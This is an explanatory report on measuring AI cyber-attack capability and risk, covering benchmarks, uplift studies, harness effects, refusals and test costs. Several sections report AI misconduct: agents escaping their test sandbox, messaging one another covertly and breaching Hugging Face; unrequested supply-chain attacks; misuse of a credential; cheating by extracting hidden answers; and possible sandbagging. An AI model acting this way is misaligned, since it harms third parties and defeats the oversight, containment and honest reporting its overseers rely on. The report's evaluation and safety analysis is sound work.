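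Rodriguez and colleagues also found that evasion (staying hidden) and persistence (keeping a foothold) are under-tested. Both belong mainly to the installation and command and control stages, which together make up less than 10% of the cost. The case for testing them is stronger when failed attacks are counted. If each attempt costs 100 units and one in five succeeds, each success costs 500 units on average. If a model helps the attacker stay hidden so that two in five succeed, the average falls to 250, even though no stage has become cheaper.

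### Who gains from the model

The cost formula assumes that the attacker could carry out every stage without AI, but some attackers couldn't. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI do 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. The group presumably already had skilled people and used AI to save their time, whereas the criminal may have been unable to attack at all without it.

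*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample, made up of accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious activity. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the sample included 832 accounts over a year, and 67.3% of them had used AI to make tools for attacks. Anthropic found that the techniques people used were becoming a poor guide to how dangerous those people were. The software they built around the model was a better sign, because the most dangerous users let the model link the stages of an attack with little human help. An evaluator who tests a model with a simple harness may therefore miss what these users could do with it. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, so it does not show how common such users are.

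Uplift studies measure a model's effect on users directly. In a controlled study, one group attempts a set of tasks with the model and a comparable group attempts the same tasks without it. Rodriguez and colleagues cite the example of CyberSecEval 3, by Wan and colleagues at Meta (2024), which includes tests of people working with a model as a "copilot". A study from 2024 can't show how much the models of 2026 help, because the models and the tools around them have changed.

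A phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues (2024) comes close to an uplift study. Jackson and colleagues report that an AI system researched its targets from public information and wrote to them, and 54% clicked on the link. Ordinary phishing messages got 12% of recipients to click, and human experts did about as well as the AI. For someone who would otherwise send ordinary messages, the system gets 4.5 times as many clicks. An expert gains no extra clicks but saves the time it takes to research each target. The uplift therefore depends on the user, and a click does not mean that the attacker obtained a password or money.

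Attackers also don't have to use every new ability. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe draws on what happened with phishing after ChatGPT to doubt that rapid growth in the ability to find vulnerabilities will cause similar growth in attacks. The comparison has limits, because a model that carries out a whole attack removes more obstacles than one that writes good emails. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, adds that attackers can put up with unreliable tools more easily than defenders can, because people with a high appetite for risk can tolerate failures and collateral damage (CNAS, 2025).

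### Estimating the probability of harm

AI companies set thresholds at which a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. Jackson and colleagues reviewed these thresholds and found that many relied on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". Most also compared new models with earlier AI systems. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every step can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

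A few thresholds are numerical. The AI company Magic sets one at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key cyber tasks. The company later dropped this measure, for reasons Jackson and colleagues could not establish.

Their own proposal, from January 2026, is to estimate the probability of harm with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, connected by arrows. Each node has several possible states with a probability for each, and an arrow shows that one node affects the probabilities of another. When new evidence changes one node, a program recalculates the rest.

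Suppose, in an invented example, that the harm in question is a large rise in successful phishing. It depends on how well a model writes messages and how well email filters work. Experts estimate the probability of the rise in each combination:

| Messages | Strong filters | Weak filters |
|---|---|---|
| Expert quality | 20% | 60% |
| Ordinary quality | 5% | 20% |

They also think there is a 50% chance that the model writes at expert quality and a 70% chance that the filters are strong. Weighting the four cases by their probabilities gives a 21% chance of a large rise in phishing. A test then shows that the model does write at expert quality, which leaves only the top row:

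0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%

If the filters turn out to be worse than expected and the chance that they are strong drops to 40%, the estimate rises to 44%.

The test determined one of the six numbers in this small network, and experts supplied the other five. If the experts had put the chance of a rise with expert messages and weak filters at 30% instead of 60%, the estimate after the test would have been only 23%. A real network would have far more nodes, and many would rest on opinion because data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce.

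Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each expert's estimate as a small set of data, weighted by the expert's confidence, and correcting it as real data come in. They acknowledge that experts often disagree, that industry reports may exaggerate threats, and that there is no record of intolerable AI disasters to check the results against. Even with a perfect estimate, society would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

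Their phishing case shows how hard it can be to fill in a node even with good records. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted 1,130,393 attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. But part of the increase may have come before ChatGPT's release, and the count does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

The network may be more useful for showing which guesses matter than for producing a final percentage. An evaluator can change one number at a time, see which has the greatest effect on the result, and study that quantity first. In the invented example, better data on weak filters could matter as much as another test of the model's writing.

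### Deciding without an estimate

Companies and governments have to act before anyone can fill in such a network. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

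According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out on 7 August 2026 that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, citing the perfect ExploitBench score, the newer test with 20 recent vulnerabilities, and the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system.

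This evidence fits the first condition better than the second, because the tests concerned finding and exploiting flaws in individual systems. Whether it fully meets the first depends on how many systems count as "many", which the definition doesn't specify. One browser and one operating system are important, but they are only two systems. The outside evaluator Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but thought Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. A model can be dangerous before it clearly meets the definition, so OpenAI had good reason to act in August without waiting for proof.

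The Critical label describes capability. To release Astra, OpenAI also had to judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both from malicious users and from the model's own unauthorised actions. This judgement is closer to a risk evaluation than any benchmark is, but OpenAI published no estimate of how likely such harm was.

The effect of the safeguards is hard to quantify. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% is useful for comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, but multiplying it by a capability score would not give an estimate of risk, because an attacker can learn from a refusal and try again, and OpenAI can apply stricter limits to a suspicious account.

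The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) must instead decide what to tell organisations that might be attacked. After both Astra models had solved AISI's Zero Energy range, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results are not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He used the result to urge organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems that they cannot update or monitor. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. These measures are worth taking even if the test overstates what AI can do, because they also protect against human attackers.

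### The Cyber Weapon Index

In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen, a US defence and technology contractor, tries to summarise a model's offensive ability in a single number, the Cyber Weapon Index. The index is the average of two scores out of 100. The Vulnerability Research Score measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled programs without their source code. The test targets are a small program with a planted flaw and a large software library with a real one. The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far the model gets in taking over a network of Windows machines, with and without a stolen password.

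Claude Mythos came first among the original 18 models with an index of 80, the average of its scores for vulnerability research (74) and the network attack (86). Models with the same index can have very different scores on the two parts. Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 both have an index of 38, but Muse Spark scored 20 for vulnerability research and 56 for the network attack, and sometimes gained full control of the network, while Kimi K3 scored 38 on both parts and never did. Someone who protects company networks would probably worry more about Muse Spark, and someone who maintains widely used software would probably worry more about Kimi K3.

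Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), a web page last updated on 28 October, covers 30 models and ranks first Claude Opus 5, which gained full control of the test network in every attempt. The update also shows why a higher-ranked model is not necessarily riskier. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused the attack requests, which may have lowered their scores. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 70 for the network attack, below the best American score of 86, but people can run it on their own computers, where no company can monitor or block them. It could therefore add more risk than a stronger model with good safeguards.

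Adrian Sanabria, who writes a security newsletter, likes the index's simplicity because real attacks are usually simpler than most CTF puzzles. His main complaint in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) is that the index leaves out cost, and he suggests that even a five-figure sum might deter attackers. That objection may not hold for the newest models, since AISI later reported a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy. But that was a different network, so Booz Allen would have to publish its own costs to settle the matter.

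Sanabria also assumes that nobody tried to stop the attacks. Booz Allen calls the network "defended" and says it used the network's intrusion-detection sensors to check what the models had done. Sensors can record an attack without anyone trying to block it, so it remains unclear whether anyone did.

Booz Allen's index may understate what attackers can do, because it ranks models run without a special harness. Claude Sonnet performed about as well as Claude Mythos when the company gave it one. The company itself says that evaluators should therefore assess the whole system rather than the model alone.

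Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. The press release for the report, Booz Allen (2026), presented Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous AI attacks. The company claims its defensive methods cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. This commercial interest is a reason to check the report's wording against its method, though it does not make the measurements wrong. For example, the report's summary refers to an attack on "a real network", but the tests took place in a controlled environment that the company had set up.

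### When the model exceeds its instructions

All of these estimates start with a person who wants to attack something. An agent can also cause harm by going beyond its task, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. A risk evaluation therefore needs to measure both how often a model goes beyond its task and what it can do when that happens.

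After that incident, OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Both ran without the safeguards of the public versions. On this evidence, Astra looked much safer, although it is the more capable model.

In a simulation by AISI, by contrast, Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for Sol. The targets were outside Astra's assigned task, and OpenAI's cyber filters were off.

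The two results are compatible, because a model may respect limits in one situation and ignore them in another. Part of the gap in AISI's test may also come from a difference in skill. The reported rates count completed attacks, so a weaker model that tried just as often would have a lower rate. Completed attacks are the right measure for estimating harm, but finding out whether Astra is less obedient than Sol would also require the number of attempts.

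A third test simulated more ordinary work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised 34 serious flags for Astra over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra took a login credential and used it to read private messages. Astra's rate was about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, so a million similar tasks would produce more than 600. The number of tasks a model performs can therefore matter as much as its rate of misbehavior.

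Six days after publishing its safety report on Astra, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The warning applies to OpenAI's own test, in which no failures were observed. To estimate risk, an evaluator would have to test the model's conduct in the situations where people will use it and measure how common each situation is.

### Checking test scores against real software

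The vulnerabilities that companies find and report provide an outside check on test scores. Epoch AI made this comparison for Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026 and reached different conclusions about two skills. Its index of benchmarks had put the model well ahead of the trend in building exploits. The best models had nearly solved every public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so Epoch AI used records from real software to assess that skill.

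At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise began when Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that such models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

But Anthropic had also promised the companies up to $100 million in free use of its models. The May figure is about 3.6 times the 2025 level. If the companies had searched 3.6 times as much with an older model and found flaws at the same rate, the records would look the same. The companies' praise doesn't settle the question either, because few of them had tried the older models with a similar budget. A fair comparison would run both models on the same code with the same budget.

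The closest case suggests a smaller advance. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. However, Mythos Preview was at a disadvantage because those tools had already found the easier flaws, and one heavily checked program cannot represent all software.

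Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in searching for flaws probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Both would save people a lot of checking, even if the model finds no more flaws than its predecessors. Later evidence that models can discover flaws is stronger. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices during Irregular's tests.

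Even a perfect count of newly found vulnerabilities would not measure attacks. Defenders found the flaws behind the spring rise, and once they repair a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against anyone who installs the update. If attackers used the same skill to find flaws, those flaws would not appear in these records until somebody noticed a break-in.

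## Why is a cybersecurity score hard to trust?

Any error in a test score carries over into risk estimates based on it. Some errors overstate a model's capability and others understate it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Coding benchmarks share most of these problems, but refusals mainly affect security tests, where cheating is also harder to define.

### Old puzzles with public answers

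After a hacking competition, players often publish write-ups explaining how they solved the puzzles. A model trained on these write-ups will score too high on a benchmark that uses the same puzzles. Coding benchmarks have the same problem, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. One remedy is to use puzzles that have no public solutions yet.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested models in five live competitions in 2025. All the agents shared one team account to avoid filling the public rankings. A program between the agents and the competition kept each agent's progress separate and passed on only the first correct flag for each puzzle. Three models, each in two harnesses, solved an average of 6.3% of the live puzzles within three attempts. They solved 14.4% of 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, taken from competitions held between 2017 and 2023.

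Contamination may explain only part of that gap, because the live puzzles may have been harder. Ratings from CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, suggest that the two sets were about equally difficult, but they cover whole competitions, not single puzzles. Lee and colleagues also told two of the models not to use knowledge from training, and the number of old puzzles solved fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Chance could explain part of that drop, and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge. The three models were old by 2026, so their low success rates are weak evidence about current models.

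Another approach is to rewrite old puzzles without changing how they work. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a puzzle written in Python into 23 variants, all of which the original attack still solves. Some variants have renamed variables and functions. Others contain extra loops, conditions, functions or comments that don't affect the result, and the most heavily altered ones have encrypted text and compressed code. Nine models in 13 configurations tried each version of 16 puzzles five times.

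| Version of the puzzle | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| One kind of extra code or comment | 88.5 to 97.0% |
| All four kinds | 64.0% |
| All four kinds and new names | 55.7% |
| Encrypted and compressed, with or without other changes | 22.9 to 28.8% |

New names hardly lowered the scores, so the models were probably not relying on recognising familiar ones. The larger falls are weak evidence of memorisation, because the extra code makes a puzzle harder even for a model that has never seen it. The models reached the 200,000-token limit in 97.9% of the failures and rarely submitted wrong flags, so the rewriting mainly measured how much extra work a model could do within that limit. The rewriting also leaves the general method of attack unchanged, so a model could still remember it.

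The lowest scores would have been even lower without three puzzles that only require the player to run a supplied program, because rewriting the code does not make those puzzles harder. If the models solved these three every time, an overall rate of 25% would mean they solved only about 8% of the other 13.

An easier check is to ask a model the questions without the evidence. *Beyond Success Rate* did this with Boss of the SOC, a public exercise from 2017 in which players search the records of an intrusion. Without records or tools, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, and Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%. With both, Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% and Fable 5 scored 88.4%.

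The check doesn't prove contamination, because some of the answers may be guessable from the questions. But the differences are large enough to cast doubt on the ranking. Opus 4.8 finished 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5 on an exercise where Opus could earn half the points without looking at any evidence. Contamination does not always change a ranking, though, since the three models came in the same order in the live competitions as on the old puzzles.

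### The same model in another harness

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) measured the effect of the harness by running GPT-5 in three general coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Pi. Each agent was tested on the XBOW benchmark, which has 104 vulnerable websites, each with a hidden flag. The researchers planted a new random flag before every attempt, so a memorised flag was useless. They allowed each agent $0.75 per website and ran the whole benchmark twice. They then tried two newer models in Codex with higher spending limits.

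| Model | Harness | First run | Second run | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex | 84 | 82 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 96 | 96 | 99 |

In the first run, GPT-5 solved 12 more websites in Codex than in Pi. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 in Codex added 14. Someone who changed the model and the harness at once could therefore mistake one effect for the other. Codex tended to work longer and cost more than twice as much as the other two harnesses. It may also suit GPT-5 particularly well, since OpenAI makes both.

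The best harness can depend on the task. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), which tests attacks on the core of an operating system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 31 of 70 tasks in Claude Code and 20 in OpenCode. But on one group of 20 Windows tasks, it solved five in Claude Code and six in OpenCode.

A poor harness makes the score understate what an attacker could achieve, and better instructions don't always fix this. Dhakal and colleagues gave Codex detailed advice on security testing, and GPT-5's results fell from 70 in both runs to 64 and 58. But *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that refining the instructions over several rounds helped more than repeating the attempts. The findings are compatible because advice written in advance can distract a model, while an attacker who sees the results can keep whatever works.

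Coding scores also depend on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. In a newer comparison of three open-weight models, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the harness mainly affected how many tokens the models used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

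When the budget is tight, differences in cost between models affect their scores, as the Lyptus study showed for tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* recalculated its Cybench results as if each attempt had ended at $0.80 instead of $2.10. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.4% to 55.6%, but GPT-5.5 fell only from 94.0% to 91.5%, because it solved most puzzles cheaply. The smaller budget would have almost doubled the gap between them.

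The harness can affect how a model behaves as well as how capable it is. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary experiments in which OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked systems outside its task. This tendency could be more than 100 times lower with a public product's harness and instructions than in the research set-up. A risk evaluation that uses only the research set-up could therefore greatly overestimate misconduct in the product.

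Evaluators can deal with harness effects by naming the harness, testing several and using the best result as the estimate of capability. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which government bodies from the UK, the EU and Australia also tested settings one at a time on Cybench, changing the instructions and removing tools to see which changes affected the success rate.

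### Counting the attempts

GPT-5 solved 70 of 104 websites in each of its two Codex runs, but it solved only 59 of them both times. It solved another 22 in just one run. A report could truthfully give its score as 59 (solved in both runs), 70 (solved per run) or 81 (solved at least once). The lowest figure matters most for reliable use, and the highest for estimating what an attacker might achieve.

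Comparing scores based on different numbers of attempts can create or hide an advantage. MAPTA, a system designed for security testing, solved 76.9% of the websites with GPT-5 in its single published run. Codex averaged 67.3% per run, so MAPTA's specialized design seems to add about ten percentage points. But Codex solved 77.9% of the websites at least once in two runs. Comparing that figure with MAPTA's score would make the advantage disappear, but it would give Codex two attempts at each website and MAPTA one.

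Coding benchmarks have the same problem. A simple remedy is to give every model the same number of attempts and report both the average success rate per attempt and the share of tasks solved at least once.

### Refusals that look like failures

Most tests count a refusal as a failure, so safeguards can greatly lower a score. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 79.5%. Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts and solved the other 11. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt before using any tools and scored zero.

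Leaving out the refusals would raise Sol's score to 100%, but that figure isn't reliable either, because the model may have refused harder puzzles more often. The test alone shows only that its true solve rate is between 9.4%, if it would have failed every puzzle it refused, and 100%, if it would have solved them all.

Sol scored 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. The verification probably reduced the refusals, but the researchers could not isolate its effect. OpenAI's service may have changed between the two runs, and Luna's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6% over the same period.

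Refusals rarely distort coding scores, and they had little effect on the defensive exercise, where Sol never refused and Fable 5 refused in 5 of 93 attempts. To measure capability, evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards, which usually requires the developer's cooperation. Evaluators with only the public version can at least report refusals separately from failed attempts.

Refusals are part of what a risk evaluation needs to measure, and some test sets are designed to measure them. CyberSecEval, for example, includes requests for help with attacks and tests whether the model complies. Its second version also measures false refusals, where a model turns down a harmless request.

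The results of such tests are hard to compare. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 public sets of malicious requests, including the CyberSecEval family. The sets ranged from 100 to 12,662 requests, covered different kinds of malicious software, and used different methods to decide what counted as a refusal. None reported a standard measure of how well judges agreed on which responses were refusals.

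A model's score also depends on what the requests ask for. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished tests, in which 13 coding models refused to explain malicious software more often than they refused to write it. The difference ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. A test set that asks mostly for explanations would therefore make the same model look safer than one that asks mostly for code.

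A model that complies with a request may still give useless help. In the chatbot test by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, models complied with nearly all the requests but often answered incorrectly. Evaluators therefore need to measure whether the help works as well as how often models comply.

### Cheating and the 270-hour horizon

A model can also raise its score by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

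Sol's 50% horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the three results:

- **As failures, which is METR's usual rule:** 11.3 hours.
- **Left out:** 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- **As successes:** more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

A model's score can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. In a hypothetical example, a model tries a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if those attempts are left out. The first rule assumes the model would have failed if it had worked honestly, and the second assumes it would have succeeded. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions but loses data.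 According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR would have lost data from some of its most informative tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of rule can change the result by as much as a year and a half of progress would.

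These were software tasks, so coding tests share the problem, but it is harder to say what counts as cheating in a security test. A model that breaks into a poorly protected test server to steal the flag has avoided the puzzle but still shown some skill at attacking computers, unlike a model that finds the flag on a website.

Lee and colleagues saw the second kind of cheating when they gave an agent web search. With search, the agent solved 24.1% of the old NYU puzzles, compared with 12.6% without it. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag directly from a public source. Banning web access would prevent this, but human players also search the web for general techniques, so a ban can make the model look less capable than it would be in practice.

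*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) separates genuine solutions from shortcuts by examining the steps that agents took. Across six models, the median share of solutions that were genuine was 62% on Cybench and 86% on another benchmark, CTFTiny. If a model recovered half of the Cybench flags and 62% of those recoveries were genuine, its score without shortcuts would be 31%.

Evaluators therefore need to check how a model got its answer, as OpenAI did when it added an agent to examine attacks on browser engines. Checking thousands of attempts usually requires a language model as a judge, which also makes mistakes. Evaluators can also publish the score under more than one counting rule, as METR did. Models may recognise that they are in a test or underperform on purpose, which can make their scores misleading even when nobody detects cheating.

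### Errors in the human times

A time horizon can also come out too low if evaluators use the working times of the fastest players in a competition, as Peters did, or time only the people who succeed. Suppose four of ten specialists finish a task in about three hours and the other six give up after eight. Calling it a three-hour task understates how hard it was for most of them.

Random errors in experts' guesses of how long tasks take humans can shorten the 80% horizon even if they leave the 50% horizon unchanged. When some guesses are too long and others too short, the model's success rate appears to fall more gradually as tasks get longer. This gives the logistic formula a smaller slope, which widens the gap between the two horizons.

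Horizons for software tasks have the same weakness, but a plain success rate on SWE-bench or Cybench doesn't depend on human times. The best remedy is to have several professionals attempt each task and report how much their times vary and how many fail. This becomes harder as models improve, because the tasks that can still challenge them take people longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models are also getting harder to measure.

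### What ten runs can show

Even a fair test with no cheating gives an uncertain result if the model runs it only a few times. A 95% Wilson interval shows which underlying success rates are reasonably consistent with the result. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10 runs, p is 0.3 and the formula gives:

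(0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384 = 0.11 to 0.60

So the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. The table shows the formula applied to three results from AISI's cyber ranges.

| Model and range | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76 to 100% |

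A simpler formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), would give an interval of 100% to 100% for the last row, wrongly implying that the model could never fail. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about 7% of the time. The Wilson interval avoids this error.

Ten runs per model also give only weak evidence of a difference between the models in the first two rows. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 runs, ten each, their scores would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time by chance. The earlier version of Mythos Preview also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so the later version's 6 of 10 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The later version also solved Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security describes as previously unsolved, and that makes a real improvement more likely.

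Having few runs doesn't bias a score, but choosing the best of several uncertain results raises it. This is usually less of a problem for coding benchmarks because they have more tasks. A model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified has an interval of 76 to 83%, while one that solves 32 of the 40 puzzles in Cybench has an interval of 65 to 90%. These intervals assume the tasks are independent samples from a larger set of similar ones, and they would be wider if many tasks needed the same trick.

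More runs make the estimate more precise, but only for the network tested. With 60 successes in 100 runs, the interval for The Last Ones would narrow to 50–69%. All 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used the same machines with the same misconfigured router, so any weakness that helped one run could have helped them all.

Suppose a model can always break into half of all company networks and never into the other half. Twelve runs on one network will either all succeed or all fail, giving a success rate of 100% or 0%, although the true rate across companies is 50%. One run on each of 12 randomly chosen networks would produce about six successes. To estimate how often a model could break into different companies, evaluators therefore need to test more networks, even if they can do only a few runs on each.

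## Why are these tests hard to run and to share?

Each additional network for testing a model can take specialists months to build. Coding benchmarks are much easier to share. Anyone can download the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, run them on rented computers and check a published score. The projects are open source, so nobody has to buy licences, and the public version of a model will usually attempt the tasks instead of refusing them.

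A realistic security test needs people who know how intruders work and how companies defend themselves. It also needs the commercial software that companies use, such as Windows, and a network the model can't leave. For most leading models, the developer also has to give the evaluator a version without safeguards.

### What a test costs

Irregular spent six months building FrontierCyber, its benchmark of phones, databases and other real systems, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. Labour is probably most of the cost. Four specialists working for six months would cost $1 million at the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues used for Google's security experts. This is only an illustration, since teams differ in size and many specialists earn less.

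The cost of running a finished test varies widely. Dhakal and colleagues allowed $0.75 for each of 104 vulnerable websites, so a full run cost at most $78. On ExploitBench, Claude Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per attempt, or about $25,000 for three attempts at each of the 41 flaws. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 at the median price, and building the network almost certainly cost far more.

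Tests on real systems also have to be repeated. Irregular doesn't consider results from different dates comparable, so comparing a new model fairly with older ones requires testing the older ones again.

Evaluators can avoid some of this work by renting a cyber range. SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, which the company hosts and manages for AI developers and governments. Sharing scenarios is risky, though, because if a developer prepares a model on a scenario that a government later uses as a test, the model's score will be too high.

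### Keeping the model inside the test

To contain the effects of a test, evaluators usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agents' commands can reach. The sandbox mainly guards against accidents in coding tests, but in security tests evaluators tell the model to break into a system, and a model that is good at this may also be good at escaping the sandbox. More capable models therefore need stronger containment, but evaluators don't know how capable a model is until they have tested it.

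OpenAI's containment failed in July 2026 while several models were taking ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of what followed. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to get online. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately.

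The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks mentioned in the messages, 93% were among those 198. In their search, some agents ran commands on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports that the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

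Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and said it had notified law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI identified its models as the source. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Flaws in the package service contributed to the failure, but OpenAI also missed several warnings and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service, and the security team rebuilt it and let the tests resume. The people in charge of the response did not know about the agents' messages, and by 8 July the agents were back online.

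OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not using it in these tests. The company found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now requires this monitoring in all training and testing where models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff must pause the work after an alert of the highest severity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI is also isolating its test machines more strictly and training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

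Coding tests also have this problem. OpenAI's investigation found that an agent that had to recreate a software package instead exploited a previously unknown flaw in the test's interface to copy the original. But in a security test, a model scores well by using the same skills it would need to get out of the test environment.

### Three more organisations

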